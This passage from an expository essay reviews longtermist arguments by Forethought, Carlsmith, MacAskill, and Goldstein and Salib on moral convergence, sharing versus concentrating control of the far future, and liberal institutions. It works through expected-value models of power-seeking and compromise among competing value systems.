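People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these help with almost any aim, so people who want different things can still value them. People also have strong incentives to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation forbidding plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. And people have done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after 10 metres, but will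 be far apart after 100 miles.

If there are moral facts, people are more likely to agree about them, but less likely to want what the facts require. The correct view may seem alien to them. If moral beliefs motivate people automatically, some will avoid learning the truth. Otherwise, people may accept the truth but not act on it, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't.

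If there are no such facts, Forethought sees little reason to expect agreement, which it compares to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. People would have to settle on exactly the same theory of welfare, the same trade-offs between goods and the same rate at which each good's value diminishes. Their methods of reflection also differ, for example in how much weight they give to first intuitions and how far they are willing to move from their starting values.

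*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defends markets and democracy as the best way to manage the far future, and responds to the worry that people will avoid moral truths. It argues that a visionary who retreats to the desert to escape unwelcome arguments may die there without followers, while an evangelist who preaches to anyone who will listen risks being converted. Open exchange should therefore favour moral progress over time, as long as it spreads true ideas better than merely catchy ones. The sceptics doubt something close to this condition, because they see nothing that would make true moral ideas more persuasive.

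Carlsmith's own response doesn't depend on agreement. He thinks many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser, but he is wary of judging people by what they would do as all-powerful dictators. People have never had to pass that test to live together, because checks and balances stop any one of them from gaining such power. On this account, the problem is partly about the balance of power, and if the hedonists can ensure that nobody becomes a dictator, they don't need to know how the pluralists would rule.

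### Ten parties that might be right

In a simple example, ten parties each have an independent 10% chance of having the right values. Wrong values produce nothing of worth, and the right values produce worth in proportion to the galaxies devoted to them. The parties can each take a tenth of the galaxies, or a single winner can take them all.

If one party wins and its chance of being right is still 10%, the expected value is 0.1. Equal shares among ten parties also have an expected value of 0.1, since on average one party is right and controls a tenth of the galaxies. But the chance that at least one party is right is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

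| Parties that are right | Probability | Value of equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0 |
| One | 39% | 0.1 |
| Two | 19% | 0.2 |
| Three or more | 7% | 0.3 or more |

Sharing the future replaces a small chance that the right values control all of it with a good chance that they control a small part. If value is proportional to the share controlled, this is no improvement. Someone who finds the 65% chance reassuring either has concave values, under which each additional share adds less than the last, or expects the party that is right to do something more with its share.

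The 65% figure also assumes that each party's chance of being right is independent of the others'. If the parties all learned their ethics from the same books, or from copies of the same AI adviser, they might all be right or wrong together, in which case the chance that any of them is right would be only 10%. If exactly one of the ten is bound to be right, the chance is 100%. On a linear view, the expected value is 0.1 in both cases.

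Curvature changes the result. The table shows the expected value of each arrangement, where s is the combined share of the parties that are right.

| How the right view values a share s | Equal shares | Single winner |
|---|---|---|
| √s | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| s | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| s² | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 1 for everything, 0 for anything less | 0.0000000001 | 0.1 |

The comparison depends on the curvature of the right view, and the parties don't know which view is right. If common-sense values are right and a tenth of the galaxies satisfies them almost completely, equal shares are worth nearly 0.65. If the right view instead sets a strict condition on the whole world, ten independent territories will almost certainly fail to meet it. A party that takes such views seriously has a reason to prefer a lottery for the whole world or, better, a treaty that meets the condition everywhere.

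Trade also favours sharing, because a party that is right can exchange what it doesn't need for what it does. Without trade, a shared future in which at least one party is right is worth 0.15 on average. If trade raised that to 0.5, the expected value of sharing would rise from 0.1 to 0.33. Nobody has to know which party is right, since each pursues its own values. Forethought gives this as a reason to fear concentrated power, because the fewer people who hold power, the less likely it is that any of them has the right view and can bargain for it. But if all ten parties have linear values and want the same kind of galaxies, trade adds little.

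If a contest to decide the winner destroys 10% of the value, the expected value of a single winner falls to 0.09. Forethought sees no reason why people with correct moral views would be more likely to win by force, and their scruples could make them less likely to win. If the winner had only a 5% chance of being right, the expected value would fall further, to 0.045.

### How confident a party must be to fight

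A party may think it is more likely than the others to be right. Let r be its estimate of its own chance, and a its estimate of each other party's chance. On a linear view, a share s is worth sr + (1 − s)a, because the party also values the chance that the others are right. A contest that the party wins with probability p, and that destroys a fraction c of the value, is worth (1 − c)(pr + (1 − p)a). If r is greater than a, the contest is better when

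p > s/(1 − c) + ac/((1 − c)(r − a))

The table applies this to a party that has a tenth of the galaxies and gives each rival a 10% chance of being right. The contest again destroys 10% of the value.

| Party's estimate of its own chance of being right | Chance of winning needed to justify a contest |
|---|---|
| 10% | never worth it |
| 15% | 33% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 14% |

A party certain that it alone is right needs only an 11% chance of winning to justify fighting, while one that thinks it is twice as likely to be right as anyone else needs 22%. Doubt raises this threshold only if the party thinks its rivals might be right. If it is unsure of its own values but still certain that everyone else is wrong, a is 0 and the threshold remains 11%.

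Multiplicative values seem to favour a single ruler. In the earlier five-factor model, the future is worth 1/32 on average if the five scores are independent, but 1/6 if they are always equal. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* observes that one decision-maker, who tends to get everything right or everything wrong, could therefore be better than many people who each settle a different issue. A ruler whose scores were all 28% lower would still do as well on average as the group. The paper calls the argument intriguing but, given the terrible record of centralised power, calls for much more investigation before anyone acts on it.

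Dividing territory removes most of this advantage. If ten parties each decide all five issues within their own galaxies, and each party's scores move together, each territory has an expected value of 1/6, and so does the whole future. The argument is therefore a reason not to let different people settle different parts of one society, but it doesn't show that one party should run all the galaxies.

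### Acting on the hope of broad convergence

If other people will never share your values and small differences are fatal, you might conclude that you should seek as much power as possible. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought rejects this conclusion. It considers three ways in which values could develop under good conditions:

- No convergence: hardly any beings who start with different preferences come to share the same values and act on them.
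- Human convergence: humans generally converge with one another, but aliens and AIs generally don't converge with humans.
- Broad convergence: a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs converge with one another.

Forethought thinks fragility makes human convergence less plausible, though many people believe in it. If a mostly-great future is a very narrow target, shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to it. Something about the world itself, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, would have to draw people there, and it would presumably draw other kinds of minds too. The likelier scenarios are therefore broad convergence and no convergence.

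Forethought accepts that certainty that there will be no convergence would provide an argument for seeking power, though other arguments might outweigh it. Its estimate of what a person could achieve in that scenario supposes that you have a billionth of all power, and that the future is on track to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you controlled everything. That fraction is larger than your share of power because you may be able to influence the most important decisions and gain from moral trade. If a lifetime of successful power-seeking multiplied your power by a hundred, you would add roughly a millionth of the value the future would have under your full control.

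Under broad convergence, there is much more value to protect. Forethought supposes that civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the best feasible value on average, giving an expected value of 0.08. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds a millionth, because a surviving future is worth 0.1 on average. Raising the average value of surviving futures by a millionth of the best feasible value adds slightly less. MacAskill thinks someone who devotes their life to the problem can do better than this, so cooperative work under broad convergence achieves more than power-seeking under no convergence.

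He also gives a more personal reason, which he calls much more debatable. He expects to care more about what happens under broad convergence, because he thinks reflection is then much more likely to leave him with strong preferences about the whole cosmos. Without convergence, he expects his preferences to stay closer to common sense, which would lower the stakes for him.

Comparing the stakes can't guide a decision without probabilities. If no convergence is nine times as likely as broad convergence, cooperative work has to add more than nine millionths under broad convergence to beat power-seeking, which means improving surviving futures by about 11 parts in a million instead of one. A dedicated person might manage this, but the conclusion is less secure than the original figures suggest.

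The argument also concerns individuals with very little power, and Forethought notes that it fails for anyone who is already extremely powerful. Suppose a party has a tenth of the galaxies and could double its share. Under no convergence, this would add 0.1 to the value of the future on a linear view. To do as much good under broad convergence, the party would have to raise the future's expected value from 0.08 to 0.18. The calculation therefore applies least to the governments and companies most able to start a contest for the future.

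A critic could add that the argument sets aside the case in which fragility does the most damage. If values don't converge, a rival's galaxies are worth almost nothing to you, so winning is most tempting. That you could do more good in a different scenario doesn't make this one less likely or settle what you should do in it. A party that gives up part of its share in the hope of convergence may get nothing in return.

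The critic is right about that, but even without convergence, a contest usually isn't justified. If a contest would destroy anything, a party with linear values should prefer a share equal to its chance of winning. It has a reason to bargain for more, and perhaps to build up its influence, but not to fight when it could have a fair division. Its rivals can reason the same way, and if they all seek power, much of the effort will cancel out. The danger comes from parties that have convex values, can win easily or don't trust the others to keep a deal.

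Forethought offers further reasons to cooperate that don't depend on convergence. People usually achieve more when they pursue goals that others share. And someone who didn't know which party they would belong to would rather increase the total than one party's share. Forethought admits that these arguments have limits, since abolitionists and campaigners for women's suffrage spent decades building influence before they could change society.

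If broad convergence is true, sharing has a further advantage. Suppose each of the ten parties has a 30% chance of converging on the right values, again independently. A single winner has a 30% chance of being right, but there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten parties is right.

### When views disagree about the stakes

A person who is unsure which values are right also has to decide how much each possible view should count. Forethought shows in *No Easy Eutopia* how much this can matter. It considers someone who divides their confidence equally between three utilitarian views. On one, value has no upper or lower limit. On another, it has both. On the third, it has an upper limit but no lower one, so things can only get so good but can always get worse. With extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, as before, the views value two other outcomes as follows:

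| View | Value of the worst feasible future | Value of a common-sense utopia |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0.0001 |
| Upper and lower limits | −1 | 0.8 |
| Upper limit only | −10,000 | 0.8 |

The person has to choose between two plans. The safe plan has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If the eutopia counts as the best feasible future and the dystopia as the worst, the three views value the plans as follows:

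| View | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Upper and lower limits | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Upper limit only | 0.77 | −999.3 |

A simple average of these figures gives 0.53 for the safe plan and about −333 for the ambitious one. It assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Forethought rejects this assumption because the assumption ties each view's influence to the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone using this method would then have had to cut the unlimited view's weight in choices among familiar options to less than a billionth of what it had been.

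Another method is to find something two views agree on and scale their values to match there. Suffering adds up without limit on both the unlimited view and the view with only an upper limit, so it is natural to assume that the worst future is equally bad on both. That future is worth −1 on the unlimited view and −10,000 on the other, so all the unlimited view's values must be multiplied by 10,000. The two views with limits seem to agree about the value of good futures, so their figures stay the same. The averages are then about 167 for the safe plan and 1,667 for the ambitious one, which makes the ambitious plan better by a factor of ten.

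Another method rescales the views so that the values each assigns to the possible outcomes have the same variance, which prevents any view from having higher stakes in general. Forethought reports that this makes the plans almost equally attractive, with the safe one slightly ahead. It draws no firm conclusion about which plan is better, but it thinks that, on the most plausible methods, the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unlimited view. That view should then have the most influence when all the options are better than extinction.

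The same difficulty arises in choosing between a compromise and an attempt to win. Suppose the hedonists give equal credence to a concave view, on which half the galaxies is worth 0.9 times as much as all of them, and a convex view, on which half is worth 0.05 times as much. If the stakes are the same on both views, half the galaxies is worth 0.475 to them, slightly less than the 0.5 they would get from a fair lottery for the whole. If the stakes are twice as high on the concave view, half is worth 0.62 and they should share. If the stakes are twice as high on the convex view, half is worth 0.33 and they should choose the lottery. Their choice depends on how the stakes on the two views compare, which neither view determines.

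Some concessions make sense on almost any weighting of the competing views. If the hedonists suspect that common-sense values may be right, they can set aside one galaxy in 20 billion for a common-sense utopia. Even if they multiply the value of the linear view by 10,000, they lose only 0.0000005 on the scale where that utopia is worth 0.8. Forethought recommends giving easily satisfied views a small fraction of all resources for this reason. Doubt about one's own values supports the same division of resources that trade would produce between a majority with common-sense values and a minority of total utilitarians.

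### Institutions that correct mistakes

People who can't tell which values are right can look for institutions that make mistakes easier to reverse. Goldstein and Salib argue that democracy does this well. Voters can remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and losing parties accept defeat because they expect to have another chance. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly, not know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib think this advantage will matter more in the far future, when things can go wrong in more ways and a dictator might live for a very long time.

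Sharing is worth more if parties that are right can persuade those that are wrong. Suppose that in the ten-party example, whenever at least one party is right, it eventually persuades a fifth of the wrong parties. The expected value of sharing on a linear view then rises from 0.1 to 0.21. If it persuades half of them, the value rises to 0.38. A single winner who has silenced everyone else has nobody left to learn from. But if ideas spread at random, the expected value of sharing stays at 0.1, and if wrong ideas are more persuasive than right ones, it falls.

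Elections also correct only mistakes that voters notice and care about. Forethought points out that many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, which chickens in factory farms can't do. Future societies could design digital minds that willingly serve others and never complain, even if their servitude is wrong. People who never exist can't object either. A future could therefore lose most of its value while every voter is content, and fragility makes this kind of error especially likely.

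Goldstein and Salib think Forethought and other longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, underestimate ordinary institutions. They point out that the argument that the future may become locked into one set of values relies on a single institution gaining unchallenged military and economic dominance. No institution in history has had such dominance, and elections, individual rights and the separation of powers exist partly to prevent it. But Goldstein and Salib assume that AGI emerges in societies where those safeguards still work. The hedonists have less reason to be reassured if the pluralists are about to gain a decisive military advantage.

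They also object to the claim that linear views gain little from trade. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. By trading, both could reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach, and use them better. Forethought had called large gains between such views unlikely, not impossible, and was discussing trade in resources the parties already have. If specialisation increased the usable galaxies by 5%, two parties with equal shares would each get 0.525 of the original total instead of 0.5. This gain is a real reason for peace, but a single owner of all the galaxies could specialise too.

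Another objection concerns what MacAskill calls viatopia, a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. Goldstein and Salib imagine a small group with good morals that could end democracy and seize power. The seizure has a 20% chance of success and would then produce a society worth 0.5, while keeping liberal institutions would certainly produce one worth 0.45. Only the seizure could lead to viatopia, but its expected value is 0.10. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which option MacAskill's idea recommends. On the scale used here, the liberal option is clearly better, and Forethought says there is nothing special about passing the halfway mark. The example also favors the seizure by assuming that the group's morals really are good. If the chance of that were 30%, and a society built on bad morals were worth nothing, the seizure would be worth 0.03.

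One possible response to doubt about one's own values is a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out what matters before it does anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib worry that this would require illiberal restrictions. Even at 3% annual growth, the economy would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years, so a society that wanted to reflect before it changed would have to block ordinary growth, and perhaps the settlement of space. They would rather assign property rights in space and let markets reallocate the resources. But if settlers can defend their galaxies indefinitely, mistakes in their early choices could be among the hardest to correct.

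Their case for markets also relies on the idea that welfare consists of satisfied preferences. Markets are efficient at satisfying preferences, so Goldstein and Salib think a liberal future could go well even if its values never improved. They acknowledge that lock-in would be more worrying if welfare consists of specific goods such as pleasure, art or friendship. The hedonists and the pluralists both hold theories of that kind. A market could give everyone what they want and still fill most of the galaxies with the wrong things by either group's standards.
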